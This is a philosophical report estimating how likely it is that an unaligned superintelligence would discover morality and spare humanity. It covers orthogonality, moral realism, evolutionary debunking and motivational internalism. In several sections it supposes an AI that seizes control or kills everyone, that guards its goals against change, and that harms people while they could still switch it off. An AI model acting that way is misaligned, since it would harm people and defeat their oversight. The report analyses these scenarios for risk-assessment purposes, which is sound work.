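# The probability that superintelligent moral convergence would avert AI catastrophe

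## The hope that a superintelligence would become moral, and the four conditions it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual worry is that its makers may fail to align it, that is, to give it goals that fit human interests. An AI with the wrong goals and far more ability than its makers could kill or permanently disempower everyone. One reply is that the makers' failure might not matter, because a mind that clever would work out what is morally right, just as it would work out physics and mathematics, and would act on what it found. On this view, it would not wipe out humanity because doing so is wrong.

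In this report, benign convergence means that a superintelligence nobody successfully aligned comes to hold, and act on, a moral view that leaves humanity safe. Its probability depends on some old disputes in moral philosophy and some newer ones about what kind of mind an AI would be.

### The hope and the orthogonality thesis

Hendrycks (2023) states the hope plainly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, though he does not share it. He starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's observation that people have widened the circle of those they care about, from family and tribe to other nations and races. Many people regard this as progress, like progress in science. If humans grew more altruistic as they advanced, AIs might too, and by the time they could threaten humanity they "might also have the decency to refrain".

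The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* by considering the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could still ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. A superintelligence by definition outdoes humans in virtually every domain, so it is hard to see why it could not do the same. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for AI catastrophe relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". The claim that an AI could escape human control assumes general intelligence, which includes reflection on goals, while the claim that an AI could have any goal assumes only skill at reaching goals that someone else has set.

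Sekatskaya (2026) compares morality with mathematics in *Against Coercion*. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem get the same result, and if moral truths are real in that sense, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. She does not call this certain, because what the truths are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions. She adds that someone can recognise an obligation and still not meet it.

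The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, counts against this hope. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the sand grains on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to fill the universe with paperclips. He allows small exceptions. A system with very little intelligence could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

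Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Many philosophers expect more than that of a fully rational agent. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around his odd preference. An AI could likewise be less than fully rational, and lack whatever faculty lets a rational being grasp moral facts, while being extremely good at achieving its goals.

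David Hume's view of motivation supports Bostrom's thesis. Hume thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act and that some desire must also be present. A related doctrine, the Humean view of practical reason, says that what an agent has *reason* to do depends on what it already wants. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its makers might also build it so strangely that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

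The orthogonality thesis settles less than people on either side tend to assume, because it is only about what is possible in principle. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung finds the same gap in Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to a situation's moral features may be bound up with learning to respond to its other features. If Railton is right, an immoral superintelligence is still possible, but the ordinary ways of building a superintelligence would tend to produce a moral one.

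*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims only that high intelligence can exist without good values. But it could matter a great deal to an estimate of how likely benign convergence is.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, relays a picture from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that allows for possibilities between these two extremes. In it, an AI repeatedly revises its final goal, tracing a path through the space of all possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the path could end almost anywhere. If every superintelligence finds and obeys the one true morality, there is only one endpoint. But there might be several endpoints, some good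 for people and some not, and alignment would then mean starting the AI near a good one.

### Realism, cognitivism, access and internalism

Four terms from moral philosophy are needed to take the hope apart.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist about cruelty holds that torturing a cat for fun is wrong even in a town where everybody approves of it. By contrast, the rule that cars keep to the left is correct in Britain only because people there settled on it.

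Cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs and so can be true or false, is weaker than moral realism. For a cognitivist, "stealing is wrong" is the same sort of remark as "the shop is shut". A non-cognitivist thinks it is closer to booing, which expresses an attitude and cannot be true or false. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* lists cognitivism as one component of realism, alongside the claim that at least some moral judgments are true. A person can therefore be a cognitivist without being a realist. Error theorists, for example, hold that moral judgments are beliefs and that all of them are mistaken.

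Epistemic access is an AI's ability to find out the moral truth, if there is one. A moral truth could exist without the AI being able to discover it. For example, there is a fact about how many coins were in a jar last week, but if nobody counted them and the jar has since been emptied, that fact may be impossible to recover.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that there is a necessary link between sincerely judging an act wrong and having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. Externalism denies that the link is necessary. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future societies will aim at what is good, illustrates the difference with giving to charity. If internalism is true, people may dislike lectures on their duty to give because they sense that believing the lecture would push them to give. If externalism is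 true, they can fully accept that they have this duty and still not give.

Internalism is neither sufficient nor necessary for the motivation the hope needs. Even if internalism is true, an AI might feel only a faint reluctance to do wrong and override it, which would protect nobody. And even if externalism is true, an AI might happen to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, so learning the moral truth would change its conduct. Philosophers call this wanting the good "de dicto", as opposed to wanting some particular thing that one happens to think good.

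### From three conditions to four

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, a name that reflects his doubt that it holds. He had already set out its parts in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). They are moral realism, a "moral cognitivism" that allows any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn the true morality, and a moral internalism that compels any such agent to act on it once it knows. He uses "cognitivism" in a nonstandard sense, to mean access to moral truth. His internalism is also much stronger than the textbook kind, which requires only that the agent have some minimal motivation to act morally. Dung's restatement of the argument replaces "cognitivism" with the clearer condition that moral scepticism, the view that moral knowledge is out of reach, is false.

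Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, divides the argument differently, into three premises. He says that anyone who trusts intelligence to bring morality must be confident of all three: that moral claims can be true or false and reason can discover which; that the true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them; and that AIs which know about morality will base their decisions on it rather than on something else. He grants that any of these could be true, but says that betting the future of humanity on all three "would be folly".

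| | Realism | Access | Motivation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström | moral realism | "moral cognitivism" | moral internalism | a separate question, outside the Tall Order |
| Dung | moral realism | no moral scepticism | moral internalism | a footnote |
| Hendrycks | premise 1 | premise 1 | premise 3 | premise 2 |

The lists differ most in the last column, and Hendrycks is right to give it a premise of its own. Häggström himself gives the reason when he asks whether the Tall Order, if true, would save anyone. He refers to a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If that theory were the moral truth, a superintelligence that knew and obeyed it would have strong reason to rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces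 the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so everyone would die even though every part of the Tall Order held.

The fourth condition concerns the content of morality. The moral truth must be such that an AI acting on it leaves humanity safe. Some philosophers think that a morally justified extinction should not count against the hope. Müller and Cannon accept that the true morality might favour human extinction, and say that this would undermine the spirit of talking about a "risk". Dung remarks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. They may be right about how people ought to feel about the outcome, but anyone estimating the chance that humanity survives has to count even a morally good extinction as a failure.

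### Multiplying the conditions

The four conditions combine as follows:

P(benign convergence) = P(realism) × P(access given realism) × P(motivation given realism and access) × P(content given realism, access and motivation)

Each P is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Häggström admits that nobody is sure how to assign probabilities to claims like moral realism, which are not the empirical claims that standard decision theory deals with. He still thinks a figure strictly between 0 and 1 is more reasonable than ignoring the uncertainty. It is hard to see how anyone could weigh the hope that a superintelligence would become moral without such a figure.

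The word "given" matters because the chance of one condition can depend on whether another holds. Suppose you plan a lunch in the park on Saturday, and you need dry weather and a free table. The chance of dry weather is 50%. A table is free on 30% of dry Saturdays and 90% of wet ones, because other people also like the park when it is dry. The chance of lunch is therefore 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Multiplying 50% by the average 60% chance of a free table would give 30%, twice the correct figure. If you instead needed a friend who comes mostly on dry days, using the friend's average attendance would make the estimate too low.

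The same thing can happen with the moral conditions. Access has to be judged on the assumption that there is a moral truth, because otherwise there is nothing to find, and because the kind of truth affects how anyone could learn it. Motivation has to be judged on the assumption that the AI has learned a truth that holds whatever anyone wants. Forethought argues that, among people, moral realism makes agreement about morality more likely but makes people less likely to act on it, since a truth that doesn't depend on human wishes may require things nobody wanted to do. Content has to be judged on the assumption that a machine with arbitrary goals can discover the truth and will then obey it. Such a truth may or may not resemble the morality that people grew up with.

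The product of the four probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them, so a person who is nearly certain of three conditions but gives the fourth 10% cannot put benign convergence above 10%. Even someone who gives every condition 80% ends up at only about 41%.

The equation has no term for one way an unaligned AI might turn out kind, which does not require moral realism. In Sekatskaya's account, certain norms, such as a rule against killing members of one's own group, arise among any intelligent beings that must cooperate to survive, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. She says this depends on cooperation continuing to benefit both sides, and a superintelligence might have little to gain from cooperating with humans.

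### How much catastrophe convergence would avert

Even if a superintelligence would probably become moral, concluding that AI is probably safe requires further premises, chiefly about which systems the danger comes from. People often draw this conclusion without those premises.

An AI could do terrible harm without being superintelligent. Dung notes that a system might be able to overpower humanity if it surpassed humans in a few strategically important domains. Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument for catastrophe from superintelligence, warn that highly capable AI that cannot reflect on its goals could cause very great damage if people design or use it badly. Moral insight in a later, more intelligent system would not protect against either danger.

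As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if no AI ever became moral. Suppose also that half of this risk comes from unaligned systems intelligent enough to discover moral truth, and that these systems have a 20% chance of benign convergence. Convergence would then lower the risk by one percentage point (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2), from 10% to 9%. If all of the risk came from these systems, the reduction would be two points.

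The four conditions also don't guarantee that AIs would become moral in time. In Hendrycks's version of the hope, AIs become decent by the time they become dangerous. An AI that seized control first and thought hard about ethics afterwards would meet all four conditions too late to avert a catastrophe.

Convergence could also add to the danger. If the moral truth is something like maximizing pleasure per kilogram, and any superintelligence that learns it must obey it, then an AI given humane goals would drop them once it learned that truth. Häggström concludes that building any superintelligence in that world would doom humanity. A full account of how much catastrophe convergence averts would have to subtract these cases from the ones in which it saves people.

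## Arguments on whether there is a moral truth and whether an AI could find it

If moral realism is right and moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, that truth could apply even to a machine with inhuman goals. It would have to for moral convergence to avert catastrophe. But the same independence makes it hard to explain how any mind, human or artificial, could discover moral truth.

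### Kinds of moral truth and how an AI could find each

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, uses a strict definition of moral realism, under which nobody's attitudes, not even an idealised person's, make a moral claim true. This definition excludes several views that sound realist.

The main attraction of realism is that some moral claims seem true whatever anyone thinks of them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006), which argues against realism, gives the example that Hitler was morally depraved. A realist thinks this would stay true even if everyone alive came to admire him. Many people find that hard to deny, though philosophers remain divided about realism.

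Non-naturalist realists think that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact, not physical, psychological or social, and that they cause nothing. On this view, no instrument could detect them, so an AI would have to discover them by thought alone, as people try to. That could make progress fast. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophy needs no physical experiments, so AIs would not have to wait for any.

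Naturalist realists think that moral facts are certain natural facts, much as water is H2O. This looks more promising for an AI, which could be superb at discovering natural facts, though it would also have to know which of them are the moral ones. It might measure how much pleasure, freedom and knowledge a person's life contains and still not know which of these makes the life good. Street notes that leading naturalists, such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, expect to settle that question by ordinary moral reasoning, which starts from the moral judgments people already make. An AI would also need some moral judgments to start from.

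Other naturalists hold that people's attitudes determine which natural facts count. In Peter Railton's account, what is good for Ann is whatever she would want herself to want if she had full information. If her deepest attitudes changed, her good would change with them, so Street does not classify the account as realist. On a related view, the word "good" refers to whatever the speaker's community values. Two communities with different values would mean different things by "good", and neither would be making a mistake. An AI could easily learn what humans mean by the word, but if its own values were different, it would not be making a mistake by pursuing something else.

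Moral truth might also be whatever people who want to do right would agree on after ideal reflection. Under Shafer-Landau's definition this isn't realism either, because idealised attitudes make the moral claims true. But it would make an AI's task easier, since the AI could find the answer by predicting how people would reason. However, people might never agree, no matter how long they reflected. Agreement would be much less likely if the reflection of every possible mind counted, including minds that want only paperclips.

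Street favours constructivism. In the version she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if their judgment that they have it would survive in "reflective equilibrium", the state they would reach by adjusting all their value judgments until the judgments fitted together. An AI could discover this kind of truth by examining itself, but a paperclip maximiser that did so would conclude that it had strong reasons to make paperclips.

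| View | What makes a moral claim true | How an AI could find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | moral facts of their own kind, which cause nothing | thought alone | explaining why its intuitions would match the facts |
| Naturalist realism | certain natural facts, whatever anyone's attitudes | science plus moral judgment | knowing which natural facts are the moral ones |
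| Ideal convergence | what people would agree on after reflection | predicting people's reflection | people may never agree |
| Constructivism | the agent's own values, made coherent | examining itself | the answer varies with the agent's goals |

The views on which an AI could easily find moral truth therefore give little support to the hope that moral convergence would avert catastrophe. On these views, moral truth depends on human attitudes, which an AI may have no reason to care about, or on the AI's own attitudes. Only the two realist views describe a truth that an AI with alien goals would be mistaken to ignore, and both have serious difficulty explaining how an AI could find it.

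### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument starts from biology. A creature that valued its own survival and its young would leave more descendants than one that treated danger as a reason to go ahead or kinship as a reason to attack. So natural selection should have pushed our ancestors towards some values and away from others, and common human values fit that expectation. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Hardly anyone thinks altruism deserves punishment. Chimpanzees, too, seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food.

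Street thinks natural selection acted on crude inclinations, long before anyone could put a judgment into words, and that these inclinations later influenced people's moral judgments. She doesn't claim that genes dictate anyone's moral opinions. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human ethics would probably look very different. She admits that the biology is partly speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on it.

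A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. Street thinks that both possible answers fail.

Suppose the evolutionary pressures that shaped human values had no relation to the moral truth. They would then have acted on those values like wind and tides on a boat bound for Bermuda, which might arrive, but only by luck. Since an enormous number of value systems are possible, most human moral beliefs would probably be false.

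A natural reply is that people can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on their values, and reflection has changed those values a great deal over the centuries. Street answers that people can test a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, so if evolution distorted all of them, the judgments used in the test are distorted too. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) similarly argues that rational reflection about morality is not autonomous, so it cannot rescue moral knowledge from the influence of evolution.

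If evolution's influence on our moral beliefs is related to moral truth, the obvious proposal is that ancestors who could perceive moral truths did better than those who couldn't, just as ancestors who could spot predators did. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account, which says that believing they should care for their children helped our ancestors because it made them do so, whether or not the belief was true.

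Street thinks the adaptive link account is better science. It is simpler, because it doesn't need moral truths. It is also clearer, because unlike a predator, a non-natural moral truth can't hurt someone who fails to notice it. Finally, it explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, even though many reject this tendency when they think about it. The adaptive link account explains why they have it, but the tracking account can't, because it explains moral beliefs by their truth.

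Naturalists seem better placed, since natural facts can affect survival, but Street argues that they only postpone the problem. To know which natural fact goodness consists in, people would need to have evolved a sensitivity to such abstract truths, and it is even harder to see how that would have helped our ancestors survive.

A realist can also say that moral knowledge is a by-product of other abilities. People can do astrophysics, for example, though they didn't evolve to do it. Street replies that such specialised abilities don't appear by pure accident, any more than the human eye did. Astrophysics grew out of more basic skills for understanding the physical world, which were useful. The realist would have to identify a more basic skill for detecting moral truth and explain where it came from.

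Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truth depends on attitudes. Someone else might keep realism and conclude that people know very little about morality. The choice between these conclusions matters little for an estimate of benign convergence, because the argument is evidence against realism and access both being true. Leaving lucky accidents aside, someone who is 60% confident that the dilemma is sound and applies to AIs can't put P(realism) × P(access given realism) above 40%.

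### Does the dilemma apply to an AI?

Street's argument might seem not to apply to an AI, whose moral beliefs, if it has any, come from training rather than natural selection. A language model learns to predict vast amounts of human writing, and developers then reward some of its answers over others.

However, Street says at the end of her paper that evolution is only one example. The same dilemma arises for any cause that influences moral beliefs extensively enough to put them in general doubt, if the best scientific explanation of its effects does not refer to moral truth. Training meets both conditions. It accounts for practically all of a language model's statements about morality. The best explanation of the model's statement that cruelty is wrong is that people have often written so and that raters liked the answer, and this explanation would be the same if cruelty were permissible.

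Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt a thought experiment from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it. A superintelligence that studied its own training would be in a similar position about its moral beliefs. You could check the belief about baobabs by going to Australia, but if non-naturalists are right about moral facts, the AI would have no comparable way to check its moral beliefs.

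Learning about evolution could also improve an AI's moral views, because some debunking arguments target only part of morality. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not an impartial concern for everyone. An AI might use arguments like this to remove biases that people find hard to overcome, but it would need to avoid taking them too far. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that gives up prejudice against other species because it stems from tribal instincts, and then stops treating friends and family as important for the same reason.

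Constructivism only partly avoids these arguments. As Dale and Saad point out, the claim that morality depends on attitudes is supposed to be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, so someone could raise the same doubts about it.

### Enoch's reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks realists have to explain why people's moral beliefs match the moral truth more often than chance would predict. If moral truths cause nothing, they can't produce the beliefs, and if realism is right, the beliefs can't produce the truths either. But a third factor could explain both, just as hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings, although neither affects the other.

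Enoch's third factor is survival. Evolution pushes creatures towards moral beliefs that promote survival. If survival is usually at least somewhat good, those beliefs tend to be at least roughly true, even though evolution doesn't select them for being true. Enoch calls this a "pre-established harmony".

The match between moral beliefs and moral truth doesn't have to be close. Realists don't think moral intuition is infallible, and people can improve a weak initial match by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Enoch also accepts that some luck remains, since evolution happens to favour something good. He thinks one coincidence is better than a separate one for every moral belief, and that an unexplained coincidence makes realism less plausible but doesn't refute it.

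Enoch can be criticised for assuming one moral truth, that survival is good, in order to show that people can know moral truths. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* argues that the two most popular replies to Street both have serious problems. One is the reply that evolution favoured moral dispositions that were in fact reliable, whether or not their reliability was the reason, and the paper calls this reply unacceptable in principle. Enoch's reply seems to be of this kind. He could answer that people also have to use their eyes to check that their eyes work. But an account of how eyes evolved mentions the things that eyes see, whereas his account of how moral beliefs evolved would be the same if survival were worthless.

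Even if Enoch's reply works for people, it only partly carries over to an AI. A system trained on human writing could inherit whatever match evolution produced between human beliefs and the moral truth, but other kinds of training could weaken that match. If developers rewarded an AI mainly for winning games, closing sales or finishing software projects, Enoch's reply would need a premise such as "closing sales is usually good", which is much harder to believe than the claim that survival is.

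A superintelligence could also understand human moral beliefs perfectly without sharing them, just as a historian may know exactly which acts the medieval church considered mortal sins without thinking any of them sinful. The inherited match would help it only if it treated human judgments as evidence about right and wrong, not just about humans.

### The parallel with mathematics

Realists often point out that mathematics raises a similar puzzle. Numbers don't cause anything either, and humans didn't evolve to do number theory, yet people know a good deal about it. If mathematical knowledge is a by-product of a general ability to reason, perhaps moral knowledge is too.

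An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and modal truths. Modal truths are about what is possible or impossible, such as that there can't be a married bachelor. The AI would learn both mathematical and modal truths through general reasoning ability rather than observation. If moral truths are similar, it should learn them in the same way, and it would be very odd for a superintelligence to master everything except ethics.

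*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an essay on an online forum, presents an even more general version of the argument. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, and moral truths are part of reality, so more intelligent agents should tend to have more true moral beliefs. But agents could have more true beliefs overall without having more true moral beliefs. One commenter adds that an AI barely able to overpower humanity could be far below the level of intelligence at which the tendency would become reliable.

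Bentham's Bulldog makes a related argument. People know that stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a longer past, though no test could confirm either claim. Evolution did not select people for this sort of knowledge, so it must have come with a broader ability to reason. AI developers might aim directly at good philosophy, and should then get more of it than evolution did.

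But mathematics differs from ethics in ways that weaken the parallel. Because the physical world has a mathematical structure, mathematical mistakes can harm animals. If three lions go into the long grass and two come out, an animal that thinks none are left is in danger. Logic also connects mathematical truths so tightly that a few correct starting points lead to many others, and errors often show up as contradictions.

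Mathematics is also easier to teach to an AI. A computer can check a proof line by line, so developers can reward correct proofs, which is one reason AIs have become so good at them. Ethics has no comparable check, and Bentham's Bulldog considers this the biggest part of the challenge. The essay discusses a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which ones do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those AIs about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this could fail if getting ethics right depends on starting with the right intuitions.

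### Why good reasoning might not be enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that the moral conclusions people reach depend on where they start. He is a moral realist, but he doesn't believe that intelligence reliably leads to moral truth. He explains why by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality, which roughly corresponds to intelligence, means following methods that can be described without taking a moral position, such as considering competing evidence and avoiding contradictions. Substantive rationality, which is closer to wisdom, means responding correctly to the reasons there are.

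Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how someone could be procedurally rational and still have unreasonable preferences. The man has his facts right, his preferences are consistent and he plans well, so he may be procedurally perfect. Yetter Chappell would still call his attitude to Tuesdays crazy. Greater intelligence would not necessarily change that attitude, because his outlook is internally consistent.

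Yetter Chappell compares the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that is as coherent and defensible as it can be. Every thinker starts somewhere on the web, and reasoning usually leads towards a nearby centre. Nothing marks the true beliefs, so a thinker who arrives at a false centre has no way to tell. From most starting points, a thinker would never reach the truth. Yetter Chappell thinks humans can reasonably believe they are heading towards it, but only because they started with good moral judgments.

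Two superintelligences could start from different moral beliefs, one that suffering is bad and the other that only symmetrical arrangements of matter have value. After centuries of reflection, each might have a consistent theory and an answer to every objection. In that case, the first could not point to any error of logic or fact that the second had made.

This seems to weaken the argument from mathematics. Yetter Chappell allows that procedural rationality might be enough for modal knowledge, if false views about what is possible are incoherent. But false moral views don't seem to be incoherent. If they aren't, an AI could master mathematics and logic and still have no advantage in ethics.

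Bentham's Bulldog thinks reasoning does more than make beliefs more coherent, because otherwise it would be hard to explain how people have so much philosophical knowledge. For example, philosophers have learned that two views are false: logical positivism, which holds that claims nobody can verify are meaningless (logic and mathematics aside), and average utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being.

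Both examples fit Yetter Chappell's picture quite well, however. A standard objection to logical positivism is that it is incoherent, because nobody can verify the doctrine itself. Average utilitarianism fails for a different reason. It implies that if everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly less agony makes things better, since it raises the average. Nearly everyone finds this absurd, but an AI that didn't could accept the theory without contradicting itself.

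Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could, even in principle, create AIs able to settle the major moral questions correctly, and leaves open whether superintelligence would bring great philosophical ability by default. The estimate covers AIs that people carefully design for this purpose, so the chance should presumably be lower for a superintelligence that its makers failed even to align.

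### An AI that feels nothing

If people are sure of any moral truth, it is probably that intense pain is bad, and they seem to know this from how pain feels. An AI without feelings might know everything about how pain affects the nerves and behavior and still lack that evidence, just as someone blind from birth can learn the physics of light without knowing what red looks like.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if moral knowledge does require consciousness, people should create conscious AIs to do the moral thinking.

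Under the first reply, the AI would rely on people's testimony. That is often good enough, since a colour-blind person can know that a tomato is red because other people say so. But Street's argument gives the AI a reason to distrust this testimony, because evolution would have made people hate the sensations of injury whether or not those sensations were bad. The second reply is useful advice for people who still control which AIs get built. It doesn't help with an unaligned AI that feels nothing, unless that AI suspects it is missing something and decides to give itself experiences.

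Street's own account of pain weakens the objection, but it also undermines realism. She suggests that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is inclined to treat it as something to stop. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say they still have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it is hard to see why it would still give him a reason to end it. An AI could learn about such inclinations without having them, by studying the creatures that do. But the badness of pain would then depend on those creatures' attitudes, so Street concludes that it is not the independent fact realists had in mind. Some realists reply that they only ever meant it was independent of people's judgments, not of their feelings.

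An AI that felt pain might learn that its own pain gives it a reason to act, but concluding that a stranger's pain does too is a further step. Humanity's safety would depend on the second claim, which Street considers harder for a realist to defend.

### The premise that matters most

Whether a superintelligence would find the moral truth depends most on whether good reasoning alone can distinguish the true morality from all the coherent false ones. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of finding the truth if reasoning is enough, and a 20% chance if it isn't, because it would then have to start out near the truth. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on this one premise. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that reasoning is enough should put the AI's chance of finding the truth at 34% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), and someone who thinks there is an 80% chance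 should put it at 76%.

Yetter Chappell's objection is a good reason to stay nearer the lower figure, because nobody has shown how reasoning would expose a coherent but false morality. If he is right, it matters how close to the truth an AI starts. That depends on how good human moral judgments are, how many of them the AI absorbs in training, and whether it treats them as evidence about what is right.

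## Arguments on whether moral knowledge would move a superintelligence to act

Suppose there is a moral truth and a superintelligence has found it. The AI knows with certainty that killing everyone to make room for factories would be wrong. Humanity's safety then depends on whether this knowledge changes what the AI does.

Moral knowledge usually moves people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If a friend argued her out of this view, we would expect her to stop going. Internalists think this link between judgment and motivation is necessary, while externalists think it depends on something else in Jones, such as a desire to do right. Philosophers are divided, but the hope that a superintelligence would become moral depends on much more than internalism in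 its usual form.

### How strong the motivation would have to be

The strongest version of internalism comes from Plato, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him. On this view, anyone who truly knew the good would pursue it, whatever else they wanted, which is why Plato thought philosopher-kings could have unchecked power. A superintelligence that knew the good would be safe for the same reason. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces overriding motivation. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, and he concluded that no such values exist.

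Modern internalists claim less. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "simple internalism" for the view that everyone who makes a moral judgment has at least some motivation to act on it. Many philosophers think even this is too strong, because a severely depressed man can judge that he ought to visit a sick friend and feel no inclination to go. Many internalists therefore add a condition. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that the link between judgment and motivation holds in people who are practically rational. Others require the person to be psychologically normal or morally perceptive.

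| | In every agent | Only in practically rational agents |
|---|---|---|
| Some motivation | An AI that judged killing wrong would be at least slightly reluctant to kill | It would be slightly reluctant if it were practically rational |
| Overriding motivation | It would not kill | It would not kill if it were practically rational |

Moral motivation would make people safe whatever else the AI wanted only if it overrode all the AI's other desires. If an AI values the paperclips it could make from the Earth's surface at 100 units, and its reluctance to kill everyone weighs 3, it will kill everyone. Greater intelligence wouldn't change these weights, but it would help the AI get the paperclips.

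Even a faint reluctance to harm people could save them if it outweighed what the AI would give up by sparing them. Space contains vastly more material than the Earth does, so an AI that was already secure might lose little by leaving humanity alone. But it would risk much more by sparing people while they could still switch it off or build a rival. Weak moral motivation would therefore be least likely to protect people during that period, when the AI had the most reason to harm them.

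It is also unclear how to tell whether a superintelligence would meet the conditions in the right-hand column of the table. "Psychologically normal" describes healthy humans, and an AI may have nothing like human psychology. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if "practically rational" just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's claim is trivial. The claim would also be useless for prediction, because people would have to find out whether an AI acted on its judgments before they could tell whether it was practically rational in this sense.

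### Bostrom's reasons for doubt

Bostrom's point that an AI's other desires could override its moral beliefs is enough to answer the weaker forms of internalism.

He also considers a case much more favourable to the hope, in which anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts is bound to act on them. Even then, an AI might be a superb planner but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. A person who has never lost anyone can learn from books to predict well how the bereaved behave, without understanding grief as a widow does. An AI could likewise learn to predict what people would call cruel, and that would be enough for most plans.

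The AI might even have a reason to avoid fully understanding morality. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so Bostrom expects agents with a wide range of goals to protect those goals from change. Dung compares this to playing for a football team. If you want your team to win, starting to want the other team to win would work against that goal. A paperclip maximiser that expected moral insight to turn it against paperclips would have the same reason to avoid that insight.

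Bostrom allows for exceptions. An AI might give itself a new goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others would trust it in a deal, but the new goal would be whatever its partners insisted on, whether or not it was good. An AI might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, but then it already wanted to be good before it learned anything about morality.

### What internalism is a claim about

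Häggström's combination of realism, access and internalism seems to imply that a superintelligence would be moral, but Dung thinks this argument misreads internalism. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that motivation accompanies every agent's sincere moral judgments. But he says this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what will happen inside a mind that learns a lot about ethics. Björklund and colleagues report a comparison from the philosopher Jon Tresan. A planet necessarily orbits a star, because nobody would call it a planet if it didn't, but calling a rock a planet doesn't put it into orbit. Similarly, the definition of "moral judgment" can't make an AI care about anything.

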